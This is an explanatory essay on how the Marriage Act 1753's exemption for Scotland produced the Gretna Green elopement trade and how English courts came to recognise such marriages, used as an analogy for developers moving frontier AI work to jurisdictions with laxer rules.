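# Scotland's exemption from the Marriage Act 1753, the Gretna Green trade, and regulatory havens for AI computing and models

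## How a difference between two territories' laws becomes a trade

In May 1782 John Fane, 10th Earl of Westmorland, eloped with Sarah Anne Child, the only child of the London banker Robert Child, and married her at Gretna Green, a village just inside Scotland. The Marriage Act 1753, which required formalities for marriage in England and Wales, did not extend to Scotland. Her father cut her out of his will, as the National Portrait Gallery's *John Fane, 10th Earl of Westmorland* records, but the marriage made her a countess.

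The couple had acted in another territory to escape a rule at home while keeping the benefit at home. This is jurisdictional arbitrage. A haven is a territory whose different or weaker rule attracts people or firms from stricter territories. A territorial exemption, or carve-out, is a clause that leaves a named territory outside a law.

Governments are making rules for the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. These rules differ from place to place, and writers on AI now fear that developers might respond as the Earl did. The United Nations University's article *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (March 2026) compares such developers to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles further along the coast. It warns that firms which find safety audits too burdensome might move their work to laxer jurisdictions, though it names no firm that has done so. Nussbaum's *Offshore*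 (2023) draws the same fear from the example of tax havens and shell companies, and expects AI rules to have gaps for the same reasons that controls on money laundering do.

### The parts of jurisdictional arbitrage

The trade at Gretna had five parts. The first two were the rule at home and a territory where it didn't apply, and the third was the cost of crossing. *John Fane and Sarah Anne Child* (Clifford, 2013) reprints a newspaper report that the couple passed through Ferrybridge in Yorkshire, where the Earl gave a guinea to each postillion (a rider who guided the coach horses). The report put the bride's fortune at more than half a million, so the couple could afford the fare.

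The trade also includes people who sell the service. Robert Elliott, who called himself the Gretna Green Parson, advertised a book with the names of 7,400 people he had married there. It sold for a guinea, and he promised in *The Gretna Green Register* that there would only ever be 500 copies. Elliott was selling the book, so his figure of 7,400 deserves some caution, but it is still good evidence that performing marriages for strangers had become a business.

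The last part is recognition, which means that the home territory accepts a result obtained elsewhere as valid. If English law had treated the Scottish wedding as void, the Earl would have paid his postillions for nothing. The trade shrinks or stops if any of the five parts is missing.

Recognition does not always need a court. *Managing Regulatory Arbitrage* (Riles 2014) gives the example of American International Group (AIG), a US insurer. Traders in its British subsidiary, working under a French banking licence, took risks that US regulators largely could not control. When the trades collapsed in 2008, the American parent, and through it the American taxpayer, faced a bill of $85 billion. Because the parent owned the subsidiary, the results of the London trades, including the losses, passed to it without anyone having to certify the trades as valid in New York.

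Lawyers also use a wider term, regulatory arbitrage, which *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) defines as structuring activity to take advantage of gaps or differences in laws. Much of this involves no border, such as Uber structuring its business so that its drivers don't count as employees. Jurisdictional arbitrage is the kind that takes advantage of differences between territories' laws.

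### Connecting factors

A law applies to a person or firm only if some fact, called a connecting factor, brings them under it. Connecting factors belong to the conflict of laws, the branch of law that decides which territory's rules govern a matter involving more than one. Riles places regulatory arbitrage in this field. Her paper's abstract, in Conflict of Laws' *Riles on Regulatory Arbitrage*, describes the core problem as conduct that falls outside a regulator's jurisdiction, or under several regulators at once, while firms exploit the differences. There are three main kinds of connecting factor, and each can be avoided in a different way.

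Whether a rule applies may depend on where an act takes place. A contract may fall under the law of the place where the parties made it, and a marriage under the law of the place where the couple wed. Anyone who wants to escape such a rule can do the act somewhere else. If the act is short, as a wedding is, a trip may be enough.

A rule may instead attach to the person, through nationality, habitual residence or domicile (the territory the law treats as someone's permanent home). For a company, the equivalent is usually the place of incorporation or the head office. A day trip changes none of these, so to escape the rule a person has to emigrate or a company has to move its legal seat, which can be anything from trivial to ruinous. Shipowners found it easy. Nussbaum notes that a disproportionate share of the world's large ships are registered in Panama, Liberia and a few other small countries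 under "flags of convenience", though their owners seldom operate them from there.

The third kind of rule attaches to the market, the place where the product reaches its buyers. China's rules on generative AI, for example, apply to services offered to users in mainland China even when the supplier is overseas, according to *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a guide from a firm that sells help with compliance. A supplier can escape such a rule only by giving up those customers, not by moving its laboratory.

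Sometimes suppliers withdraw from the home territory, which is then worse off too. OpenAI temporarily cut off access to ChatGPT in Italy over a regulatory dispute. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jonathan Reynolds, the British business secretary, argued against a UK AI law in December 2026, saying it could cut Britain off from the newest models. But in October his government had tabled a clause that would let it inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026).

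### A decision rule

A small piece of arithmetic helps in reading the cases. Let S be the saving from escaping the home rule, C the cost of crossing, V the value of having the result accepted at home, and p the chance that the home territory will accept it. Someone who obeys the home rule gets V for certain. Someone who leaves saves S, pays C, and loses V with probability 1 − p. So moving pays when

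S > C + (1 − p)V.

In an invented example, S = 10, C = 2 and V = 100. If acceptance is certain (p = 1), the right-hand side is 2, so moving is worthwhile. If p falls to 0.8, the right-hand side rises to 2 + 20 = 22, and moving is no longer worthwhile. The break-even point is p = 0.92. Because so much is at stake at home, a risk of rejection above eight per cent is enough to stop the traffic, even if the haven's law and the cost of getting there stay the same.

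That result depends on S being much smaller than V, which is true when the home rule is only a nuisance. But a couple who cannot marry at home at all lose the whole value of the marriage by staying, so for them S is at least as large as V. With S = 100 and the other figures unchanged, moving is worthwhile at any p above 0.02. People facing an outright prohibition therefore have a much stronger reason to use a haven than people facing paperwork, and doubt about recognition deters them much less.

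S is a difference between two costs, since a haven has rules of its own. *The Law of Two Prices* (Partnoy, 2019) centres its analysis of arbitrage on such differences in regulatory cost. C is easy to underestimate, because it includes whatever the mover leaves behind. According to a post on the University of Oxford's law faculty blogs (2019), innovative companies have flourished in California despite high taxes and running costs because of the state's mix of laws and resources, including employment law that lets workers move freely between firms. A company that left to escape one Californian rule would lose the benefit of the others.

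The rule is crude because it treats p as known to the mover and leaves out conscience and reputation. It is useful because it shows which quantity a government changes when it tries to close a haven.

### Training, weights and compute

A wedding happens in one place at one time, but an AI model can be trained in one country and run in another for users in a third. Training is a long computation in which specialised chips process very large amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. The computing power this takes, mostly in data centres, is called compute. The finished weights are a file, and anyone who has the file and suitable chips can copy it and run the model, which means using the weights to answer requests. A developer can also rent chips abroad and use them over a network, which is known as remote access.

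A rule about AI could depend on where the developer is based, where the model is trained, where its weights are stored, or where its users are. Nussbaum imagines a firm that wants to sway a neighbouring country's election. It has a holding company in Bermuda, licenses an algorithm from Ireland, leases a data centre in Brazil and collects the profits through a shell company in Guernsey. Each of these separations is technically possible.

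Most of the rules in dispute concern frontier models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, defines these as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. This definition is awkward to enforce because it changes as the technology advances, so legislators have looked for a measure they can count. According to Mondaq's *California adopts landmark AI law*, California's law counts a model as frontier if its training used more than 10^26 computational operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Such a figure is called a compute threshold, meaning an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies.

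### Licences, filings and export controls

Licensing forbids an activity until an authority permits it. Under registration or reporting, the developer must give the authority information and may then go ahead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a gradual move from reporting to licensing. Companies would first notify the government of planned training runs, later submit a risk assessment before each run, and in time perhaps need approval, as they already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) identifies three points at which an authority could require permission: before training, before the release of the weights, and before access through an API, the interface through which other software sends requests to a model. An export control is a narrower permission rule that covers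 sending listed goods, software or technology to another country.

As of early December 2026, no law in the United States or Britain requires a developer to obtain a licence before training or releasing a frontier model. China's procedure for AI services offered to the public comes close to a licence for release, but it does not generally apply to training. Most of the world's leading developers are American or Chinese, but this paragraph does not cover every country with AI legislation. Russia's State Duma, for example, passed an AI bill in July 2026, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree.

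The American position is more complicated. In June, President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks after that, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released it widely only after officials agreed.

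The Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, calls the whole arrangement licensing in all but name. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, also records that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model, but describes the order itself as stopping short of formal licensing. Both descriptions can be accurate, because American developers have no legal duty to ask first but have seen what can happen if the government objects. It is hard to know from outside what the government expects of them, since the scheme's terms were still unpublished in October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

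The administration's other measures rely on voluntary commitments. Six companies signed a safety accord in September, which Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took as a sign that the country would stay with self-regulation. In December they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, also voluntarily, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. California, New York and Illinois have gone further and passed statutes. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to the National Law Review, a developer in California must publish a report at or before the release of a new frontier model. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes much the same duty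 in Illinois. Once the developer has published the report, it may release the model without waiting for an official response.

Chinese law uses the term "filing", but scholars disagree about what filing involves in practice. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* compares two accounts. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that many firms merely register their security assessments. Matt Sheehan found that regulators withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them, as they would with a licence. Bit Wise's own interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024 support Sheehan's account for public-facing products. Companies had to give officials test accounts before launch, and some went through several rounds of retraining. Companies that did not pass adjusted their models and tried again, so none strictly failed.

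The procedure was changing fast even then, and it has since become routine. Sabio reports that, by the regulator's count, 988 services had been filed by the end of June 2026, up from 190 in August 2024. Services that skip the procedure risk a takedown, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). Tools that a company uses only internally, including in research, usually don't have to go through it. Bit Wise also said some Chinese firms might launch abroad first while they waited for approval at home, which would be a small-scale version of the Gretna trade.

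In the decision rule, the size of S depends on the kind of duty. A developer who only has to publish a report saves little by leaving, while one who has been refused a licence is in the position of the couple who cannot marry at home. Much of the argument about AI havens therefore concerns rules that the United States and Britain have not yet made.

### What one historical case can show

Gretna Green shows how the five parts of the trade fit together and what happens when someone removes one, but not how often a difference in law leads to a trade. The border trade is famous because it flourished, and nobody kept a register of the people who looked at a looser law across a border and stayed where they were. Research has not filled the gap. *No Country for Cybersecurity Arbitrage* repeats Riles's judgement that the literature on international regulatory arbitrage is "surprisingly thin", and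 adds a case that looked like a haven. Bans on circumventing digital locks can hinder security researchers. Israel has no such ban and has a very successful cybersecurity industry, but the article found scant evidence that the lack of a ban had anything to do with the industry's success.

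## The Marriage Act 1753, Scotland's exemption and the border trade

Long before 1753, the canon law of the Church of England required a couple to marry in the parish where one of them lived, either after banns (the public announcement of an intended marriage in church on several Sundays) or with a licence from the church authorities. Anyone under 21 also needed a parent's consent. But a couple who broke these rules were still married if an Anglican clergyman had performed the ceremony. As the legal historian Rebecca Probert explains in *Control over Marriage in England and Wales, 1753–1823* (2010), such a marriage was irregular but not void, and the clergyman risked three years' suspension. Couples who wanted a clandestine marriage, as these were known, therefore had to find a clergyman with little to lose from being suspended.

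In and around the Fleet, a London debtors' prison, clergymen with no parish post to forfeit would marry any couple who paid. Probert and D'Arcy Brown (2008), in *The impact of the Clandestine Marriages Act*, report that the surviving registers record 3,547 Fleet marriages in 1720 and 5,551 in 1740. They also cite another historian's estimate that by the 1740s more than half of London's weddings took place there. The Fleet parsons had competitors. A newspaper notice reproduced in *London, Volume 4* advertised weddings at a new chapel near Fleet Bridge for a guinea, including licence, certificate and stamp, performed by a "regular-bred clergyman" who was not a Fleet parson.

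Parliament had already tried fines. The *Customs and Excise Act* of 1711, which mostly dealt with taxes on soap and paper, set a £100 fine for any clergyman who married a couple without banns or licence, with half going to whoever sued him. One of the grievances was lost stamp duty. Gaolers who knowingly allowed such weddings in their prisons faced the same fine. This applied only inside the walls, so the weddings moved out of the prison and into the "Rules", the neighbouring streets where some prisoners could lodge.

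Later bills tended to pass the House of Lords and fail in the Commons, according to *Forcing them down the aisles*, a Times Higher Education review of R. B. Outhwaite's history of clandestine marriage. Leah Leneman's *The Scottish Case That Led to Hardwicke's Marriage Act* (1999) attributes the eventual passage of a bill to one lawsuit. Jean Campbell and Magdalen Cochran each claimed to have married the same Scottish landowner, John Campbell of Carrick, and their dispute went to the House of Lords on appeal. Lord Hardwicke, the Lord Chancellor, had wanted legislation for years, and the case gave him an opportunity. The resulting Act did not apply to Scotland, even though the case was Scottish.

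### What the Act required

*An Act for the Better Preventing of Clandestine Marriage* took effect on 25 March 1754. Most of its rules were old, but breaking them now had far worse consequences. Clause I required banns on three Sundays in the parish church of each party, followed by a wedding in one of those churches. A couple with a licence could skip the banns, but clause IV required them to marry in a parish where one of them had lived for the previous four weeks. The Archbishop of Canterbury could still grant special licences to marry at any convenient time or place.

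Under clause VIII, a marriage outside a church, or without banns or licence, was "null and void to all Intents and Purposes whatsoever". Anyone who knowingly performed one committed a felony and faced fourteen years' transportation to the American colonies. The Grub Street Project's *The Marriage Act of 1753* recounts that a clergyman named Wilkinson, who kept marrying couples at the Savoy Chapel in London and claimed that the chapel was exempt, died on a convict ship at Plymouth before reaching America.

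Parents had more control over weddings by licence than over others. If someone under 21 who was not a widow or widower married by licence without their father's consent, clause XI made the marriage void. If the father was dead, the right to consent passed to a guardian or, if there was no guardian, to the mother, provided she had not remarried. A couple could ask the Lord Chancellor to overrule a mother or guardian who refused unreasonably, but not a father.

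Couples marrying by banns did not have to obtain parental consent. Clause III let a parent stop the wedding by objecting aloud in church when the clergyman read the banns. A parent who didn't object, perhaps because he was far away and had not heard about the banns, lost the chance to stop the wedding. Under Clause X, once the couple had married, nobody had to prove that they had lived in the parish, and no court could hear evidence that they hadn't. This protected ordinary couples from challenges over a technicality years later, but it also protected those who had lied about their address.

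### Objections at the time

Opponents in the Commons saw the Act as a way for great families to keep their money. Nugent, one such opponent, predicted that no commoner would marry a rich heiress again unless his father was a minister of state. The Rev. Caleb Brown quotes him in the introduction to Elliott's 1842 memoirs and agrees that the Act's main purpose was to stop commoners from marrying into the aristocracy. Caleb Brown was writing almost ninety years later and strongly disliked the aristocracy. Probert and D'Arcy Brown point instead to the large number of weddings at the Fleet. Some people also worried that strict rules would discourage the poor from marrying.

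Many Londoners wanted to keep the old system, or at least to use it while they could. According to Brown, a clergyman named Keith married 98 couples on 24 March 1754, the last day he could legally do so. Keith had threatened to take revenge on the bishops by buying a few acres of land and undercutting them on burials.

The Act's loopholes may have helped it last nearly seventy years. Probert quotes a judge who called it an exceedingly good Act but thought people might have questioned its purpose sooner "if there had not been so many ways to avoid the restraint" on minors. If he was right, the couples most likely to campaign against the Act had less reason to do so because they could avoid it.

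### Exemptions by person and by place

Clauses XVII and XVIII exempted five kinds of marriage from the Act. Three of the exemptions, for the royal family, marriages between two Quakers and marriages between two Jews, depended on who was marrying, so couples could not qualify for them by travelling.

The other two exemptions were territorial, covering Scotland and marriages "beyond the Seas". Any couple who could pay the fare could try to use them. The Act did not address English residents who crossed the border only to avoid it, or require them to have spent any time on the other side.

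Scotland had the great advantage of a land border, but some couples went by sea. In 1760 the *Gentleman's Magazine* reported an heiress's elopement to Guernsey and remarked that there were always boats at Southampton for the purpose. Probert, who quotes the report, adds another writer's opinion that no bride looked back with satisfaction on a slow sail through the rough waters off Alderney.

### Why Parliament left Scotland out

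Clause XVIII does not explain why Scotland was exempt, but the rest of the Act suggests a reason. Its procedure depended on English parish churches, the Book of Common Prayer and licences from bishops. The Union of 1707 had merged the English and Scottish parliaments but left Scotland with its own courts, its own private law and an established Presbyterian church without bishops, so Parliament would have needed a different text for Scotland. English and Scottish law had never been the same, and *The Medieval Canon Law in Scotland* (Helmholz, 2020) notes that the English jurist William Blackstone regretted Edward I's failure to combine them more than four centuries earlier.

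The exemption also had a precedent in clause CLXXVIII of the 1711 *Customs and Excise Act*, which kept that Act's marriage provisions from extending to "that part of Great Britain called Scotland". The Act of 1753 repeated the phrase, so the exemption looks like routine drafting, although someone may still have foreseen how English couples would use it.

In 1755 Hardwicke tried to change Scots law with a bill to end irregular marriage in Scotland, meaning marriage that was valid in Scots law though made without banns or a minister. Scotland resisted and the bill failed, as Dempsey (2005) recounts in *Farewell then common law marriage*. The attempt is some evidence that Hardwicke had not meant the exemption as a permanent concession to Scottish custom. By 1842 people had forgotten the bill, or at least Brown had. He thought it impossible to know why governments had left the Scottish trade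 alone, and guessed that rebellion and foreign wars had kept them busy.

The Scottish case for irregular marriage began with the couple's consent, which still mattered most in Scots law, as it had in medieval canon law. Dempsey describes the attraction as a marriage without publicity, expense or interference from family. A fuller defence came a century later from James Moncrieff, a leading Scottish lawyer, who dissented when most members of a royal commission on the United Kingdom's marriage laws opposed irregular marriage. According to Gordon's *Irregular Marriage and Cohabitation in Scotland, 1855–1939* (2015), he argued that irregular marriage encouraged people to marry regularly. He also feared that a uniform law across the kingdom would endanger the Scottish rule that children became legitimate if their parents later married. His worry about losing one Scottish rule after another would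 have made sense in 1755 too, though none of this shows what the bill's opponents thought then.

Although irregular marriages were accepted, the Church of Scotland disapproved of them. Elliott writes that it excluded couples who married this way until they had paid a small fine and taken a public rebuke. Local people who wanted to remain in good standing therefore had a reason to marry in church. A later Gretna "priest" named Lang told a visiting journalist that both of his own marriages had followed banns, and that everyone in the neighbourhood married that way. English couples went home after the wedding, so the local church's disapproval had very little effect on them.

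### The Isle of Man closes its own trade

Couples and clergymen could also avoid the English rules on the Isle of Man, then under the lordship of the Duke of Atholl. Its legislature, Tynwald, ended this in 1757 with *An Act to prevent Clandestine Marriages*. The preamble says that foreigners came to evade "the salutary Laws of their own Country", and that the traffic had harmed the islanders and made them obnoxious to neighbouring nations.

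Tynwald copied much of the English Act, often word for word, and added rules for visitors. A stranger had to live on the island for three months, and in the parish for one, before a clergyman could read the banns. A local clergyman who broke the law faced fourteen years' transportation, as in England. If the clergyman was foreign, the authorities would nail his ears to a pillory at Castletown Cross at noon, leave him there for an hour and then cut his ears off. He then went back to prison until the governor chose to release him, once he had paid a fine of up to £50 and promised to leave the island for good.

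Tynwald also copied the English ban on questioning residence after the wedding, so nobody could challenge a marriage by showing that the couple had arrived only the week before. The three-month rule therefore depended on clergymen asking about residence beforehand, which they had good reason to do because they risked the pillory.

Scotland had no waiting period for visitors until 1856. One likely reason is that Scotland, unlike the Isle of Man, no longer had its own legislature. Since 1707 any change to Scots law had needed an Act of the Parliament at Westminster, where the bill of 1755 had already failed. A ban would also have been harder to enforce in Scotland, because the English and Manx Acts worked by deterring the clergy and a Scottish marriage didn't need a clergyman.

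### How the border trade worked

Scots law recognised several forms of irregular marriage. A promise to marry followed by intercourse could create one, and so could living together for long enough with the reputation of being married. The simplest form, and the one the border trade used, was a declaration by the couple that they took each other as husband and wife. Couples usually made the declaration in front of two witnesses, according to National Records of Scotland's guide to the surviving registers. They needed no parental consent, notice or period of residence. According to The Grub Street Project, girls could marry at twelve and boys at fourteen.

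Gretna's marriage trade did well because of the roads. *Graitney*, a gazetteer entry under the older spelling of the name, puts the parish about nine miles from Carlisle and 309 from London, with 1,761 inhabitants. In the 1770s a new toll road passed through the village. National Records of Scotland's *Report on Marriages at Gretna (Part 1)* also credits the village's position a few miles over the border on the stagecoach route from London to Edinburgh. Couples were coming before the road was finished, and in 1771 the travel writer Thomas Pennant called the place "the resort of all amorous couples".

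The men who conducted the weddings were called "priests" but had no standing in any church. Joseph Paisley, who dominated the early trade, had been a tobacconist according to Electric Scotland, but Elliott remembered him as a former farmer and fisherman. Elliott had driven a stagecoach out of Carlisle and came to Springfield, the village next to Gretna Green, to look after coach horses. He married Paisley's granddaughter there and took over Paisley's practice in 1811.

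Other "priests" worked from toll-houses, where every carriage had to stop. John Murray leased several toll-houses from the road trustees and sublet them to tenants, who also conducted weddings, according to the appendix to Meliora Smith's 1934 book on the trade (transcribed in Reveley, 2013, *Irregular Marriage Registers*). One of the toll-houses stood just on the Scottish side of the River Sark, on the new road from Carlisle, so a couple in a hurry could marry there instead of going on to the village.

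Smith points out that the couple married each other by their declaration, and that two other witnesses were always present at Gretna, so the "priest" was at most a third witness or a clerk. Elliott nevertheless performed a ceremony. He asked the couple their names, where they lived, whether they were single and whether they had come of their own free will. The man put a ring on the woman's finger with words close to those of the English service, and Elliott pronounced them man and wife before God and the witnesses. Couples who expected an angry father often went straight to a bedroom at the inn, because consummation would make it harder to separate them.

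Couples also left with a certificate. At Gretna Hall, an inn where John Linton ran the trade from the 1820s, the earliest surviving certificates were plain sheets of writing paper. Printed forms followed in 1830, headed with the Prince of Wales's feathers and later the royal arms. The sheets also grew, from about 9 by 13 inches to 11 by 17. Until 1846 the wording mentioned the laws of the Church of England, which had no bearing on a wedding in Scotland. Scots law required none of this decoration, but it probably sold well because English couples wanted something that would look official at home.

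Prices depended on what the customer could pay. A poor couple might marry for a glass of whisky, while rich ones paid £50 or £100, and the postilions who had driven them from Carlisle could tell the "priest" how wealthy they were. By Elliott's account, Lord Erskine, who had once held Hardwicke's office of Lord Chancellor, arrived in women's clothes and paid £20. Paisley sometimes agreed a price with the bridegroom and later extracted a "present" from the bride, according to another chapter of Smith's book, transcribed in Reveley's *Irregular Border Marriages* (2013). Elliott once accepted a promissory note for £20 from a clergyman's son who had run out of money. He never got the £20, and the attorney he hired to recover it billed him £12.

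Innkeepers had an interest in getting couples safely married. In one of Elliott's stories, set in 1814, a father reached Gretna before his daughter and kept Elliott at dinner all day so that he couldn't marry anyone. The landlady sent two men down the road to warn the couple, who drove on into Scotland and returned three months later for the wedding. Some of Elliott's stories are suspiciously neat, but this one is consistent with how the business made money.

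Gretna had rivals elsewhere in Scotland. Coldstream and Lamberton Toll served the eastern end of the border, and a Berwick clergyman complained in the early nineteenth century that sixty to a hundred couples left his parish each year to marry in Scotland. Portpatrick, a port on the south-west coast, drew couples from across the Irish Sea and was called "the Gretna Green for Ireland". The Episcopal chapel at Haddington, east of Edinburgh, offered runaways a regular church wedding.

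### How many couples crossed

Nobody knows how many couples married at Gretna. National Records of Scotland says only that the total was "certainly several tens of thousands" over about a hundred years. The *New Statistical Account of Scotland*, a parish survey from 1834–45, gives 300 to 400 weddings a year. That rate would produce 30,000 to 40,000 weddings in a century, but there is no good reason to assume the trade was as busy in 1760 as in 1840.

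The registers cover only part of the trade. Smith gives the number of entries for five sets:

| Place | "Priest" | Years | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gretna Hall | John Linton | 1825–55 | 1,134 |
| Sark tollbar | George McQueen | 1832–45 | 342 |
| Sarkbridge tollbar | John Murray | 1843–65 | over 6,000 |
| Springfield | John Douglas | 1843–62 | 910 |
| Coldstream | William Dickson | 1844–57 | 1,446 |

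These total roughly 9,800, nearly all from the last decades of the trade. Smith gives no totals for the four volumes of the Laing family, which begin in 1783, and many other records have disappeared. Some "priests" kept their records in pocket-books, and people in Springfield gave old certificates to children as toys.

The available figures are hard to reconcile. The number of weddings fell sharply after the law changed in 1856. If most of Murray's 6,000 weddings took place before then, over 400 a year took place at his toll-house alone, more than the *New Statistical Account* gave for the whole parish a few years earlier. Elliott claimed to have been the "sole and only parson" at Gretna for 29 years and to have married more than 3,000 couples, but the Laing registers cover the same years, so he was not the only one.

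Not all the customers were escaping English law. Some couples came to Gretna Hall from Glasgow, Perth and Aberdeenshire, although the same declaration would have been valid at home. Smith calls this a mystery. Perhaps they wanted privacy or a famous name on the certificate. An entry in the register therefore does not prove that a couple evaded the Act.

Even the higher estimates are small compared with the old London trade. The Fleet had 5,551 weddings in 1740, about fourteen to eighteen times the annual figure for Gretna in the 1830s and 1840s. The border villages could hardly have handled the Fleet's customers if they had all moved north in 1754. Most had probably gone to the Fleet for a cheap or private wedding, and a church near home was a far better substitute than a village 300 miles away.

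Probert and D'Arcy Brown found that couples in the countryside largely obeyed the Act. In the Bedfordshire village of Cardington, they started from a 1782 list of inhabitants so that their sample would include people who avoided the church. They looked for 237 marriages, about a quarter of which dated from before the Act, and found all but ten in parish registers. At Kilsby in Northamptonshire, they traced marriages for 86 of the 100 pairs of parents who baptised children there in the Act's first twenty years. The register described the children of another nine pairs as illegitimate. The study does not include London, where evasion had been most common. It also can't show whether couples had told the truth about where they lived or had their parents' permission, the two points on which minors could most easily evade the Act.

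### Evasion without leaving England

A young couple who wanted to avoid their parents could take lodgings in a parish where nobody knew them, ideally in a big town, have the clergyman read the banns on three Sundays and marry. If no parent turned up to object, the lack of consent didn't matter, and clause X prevented anyone from challenging their residence later. The manufacturer Matthew Boulton, who had married his late wife's sister in London, advised a friend with the same problem to go to Scotland or "some obscure corner in London" and take lodgings there. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Lydia Bennet's uncle similarly reasons that she and Wickham could marry more cheaply in London than in Scotland, though less quickly.

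The courts narrowed this gap by requiring the couple's correct names in the banns, since a parent might not notice banns read under false ones. In *Pouget v. Tomkins*, the court annulled a sixteen-year-old boy's marriage to his grandmother's maid because the banns had left out the middle name he usually went by. But few parents could afford such a lawsuit, and it was no use against a couple who had given their real names in a church far from home.

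Probert considers banns in a strange parish a significant means of escape, slower than Scotland but cheaper. She also warns against assuming that people did something just because the law allowed it. Nobody has counted these weddings, and probably nobody ever will, because a successful deception left the same entry in the register as an honest wedding. A large survey of parish registers found far fewer marriages involving outsiders after 1754, but couples who lied about their address would appear in it as locals.

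Still, evasive weddings within England probably outnumbered those in the border trade. England had roughly ten thousand parishes, so one evasive wedding in each parish every 25 years would have made 400 a year, as many as the higher estimate for Gretna. Most couples married by banns, and many young people had left home for work in their teens, so their parents might never hear the announcement.

For the rich, the opposite was often true. Their daughters usually lived at home until they married, so if one left to marry by banns, her father had three weeks to find her. A fast carriage could reach Gretna in a few days, and the wedding took minutes. These marriages also transferred fortunes, which helps to explain why the border trade became much more famous than the lodging-houses of London. But English common-law judges continued to express doubts about marriages made in Scotland to evade the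 Act, whereas a wedding by banns in the couple's true names was secure once it was over.

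## Why English courts accepted Scottish marriages

When a couple came home from Gretna, English law, not John Linton's printed certificates, determined whether the wife had a claim on her husband's land, whether the children were legitimate and who would inherit.

English courts accepted a marriage if it was valid where the couple celebrated it, even if the same ceremony would have been invalid in England. This rule made the Gretna Green trade possible. A church court had stated it in *Scrimshire v. Scrimshire* in 1752, the year before Parliament passed the Marriage Act, though the marriage in that case failed because it broke both local and English law. In *Brook v. Brook* (1861), Lord Cranworth, one of the House of Lords judges, gave a practical reason for the rule. He said that people from Christian countries travelled so much that they often married abroad, and every country needed some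 way to decide whether those marriages counted.

### Marriages made to evade the law at home

Cranworth's reason works well for travellers, but less well for a couple who cross a border for an afternoon because their own law prevents them from marrying. Lord Mansfield, the Lord Chief Justice, raised this doubt in 1760 in *Robinson v Bland*. The plaintiff was suing on a bill of exchange, a written order to pay money, which he had received in Paris for gaming debts that English courts would not enforce. When the lawyers used Scottish marriages as a comparison, Mansfield replied that the marriages of people who went to Scotland to marry might need different treatment, and he cited Ulrik Huber, a seventeenth-century jurist from Friesland in the Netherlands.

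Huber had discussed almost exactly this problem in an example that the Crown's lawyers quoted in *Brook v. Brook*. A man from Brabant marries a close relative there with the Pope's permission and later moves to Friesland, where such marriages are forbidden. Huber thought the Frisians should tolerate the marriage. But if a Frisian took his brother's daughter to Brabant, married her and came back, Huber thought the Frisians should reject the marriage, because tolerating it would let people make a mockery of their law. He also wrote that a marriage's location was less where the wedding took place than where the couple meant to live. By that test, hardly any of the English couples who married at Gretna would have had a secure marriage.

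Mansfield's remark was an aside, and the courts did not follow it. In *Compton v. Bearcroft* (1769) they upheld a Scottish marriage even though the couple had gone to Scotland to evade the Act. In *Ilderton v. Ilderton* the common-law judges accepted that a marriage made in Scotland could entitle a widow to dower, her share of her husband's land.

The rule has lasted. *Private International Law: Choice of Law Rules in Marriage* (1985), a consultation paper by the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission (the two official law-reform bodies), describes it as absolute. A wedding that met the formal requirements of the place where it happened is formally valid in England and Scotland, even if the couple travelled to avoid the formalities at home. English courts never developed an equivalent of the French doctrine of *fraude à la loi*, which lets courts refuse to recognise an act done abroad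 to evade French law.

Under such a doctrine, a court would have had to ask why each couple went to Scotland, and the question might first come up in a dispute over an inheritance, long after both of them were dead. Under a rule based on the place of the wedding, a court needs only a witness or a register. That rule also protects people who openly evade the law as much as everyone else, and the border "priests" made their living from that protection.

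An Irish judge, Dr Radcliff, addressed the question directly in *Steele v. Braddell*. An Irish Act made a marriage void if either party was under 21 and had no consent from a father or guardian. A young Irishman went to Scotland and married a Scottish woman without that consent, and his guardian sued to annul the marriage. Radcliff dismissed the suit because he could find no case in which a court had extended such an Act to something outside it merely because the parties had meant to evade it. He accepted that a state could make its own law govern its subjects' contracts wherever they made them, but he thought the Irish Act had not done so.

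### A marriage that one party regretted

English courts also held people to Scottish marriages they no longer wanted. In 1804 John Dalrymple, a nineteen-year-old cavalry officer who had grown up in England, went to Edinburgh with his regiment and fell in love with Johanna Gordon. They signed papers declaring themselves married, without a clergyman, and kept them secret because he expected his family to disapprove. His father heard rumours and took him back to England that July. By 1806 Dalrymple had tired of Gordon's letters and asked a friend to intercept them. In 1808 he formally married Laura Manners in England, and Gordon sued.

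Sir William Scott decided *Dalrymple v. Dalrymple* in the Consistory Court in 1811. He held that English law supplies only one principle, that the law of the place where the marriage began must decide whether it is valid, and then "withdraws altogether". Scott reviewed many opinions from Scottish lawyers and found that Gordon and Dalrymple were married. It made no difference that Dalrymple was a minor, a soldier and a stranger to Scots law, since anyone who makes a contract in a country is responsible for knowing its law of contract. Dalrymple's later English church wedding to Manners was therefore void.

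Dalrymple had not gone to Scotland to avoid English law, so the case did not resolve Mansfield's doubt. But it did show that in a London court, a Scottish declaration on a few signed sheets of paper could invalidate a later church wedding.

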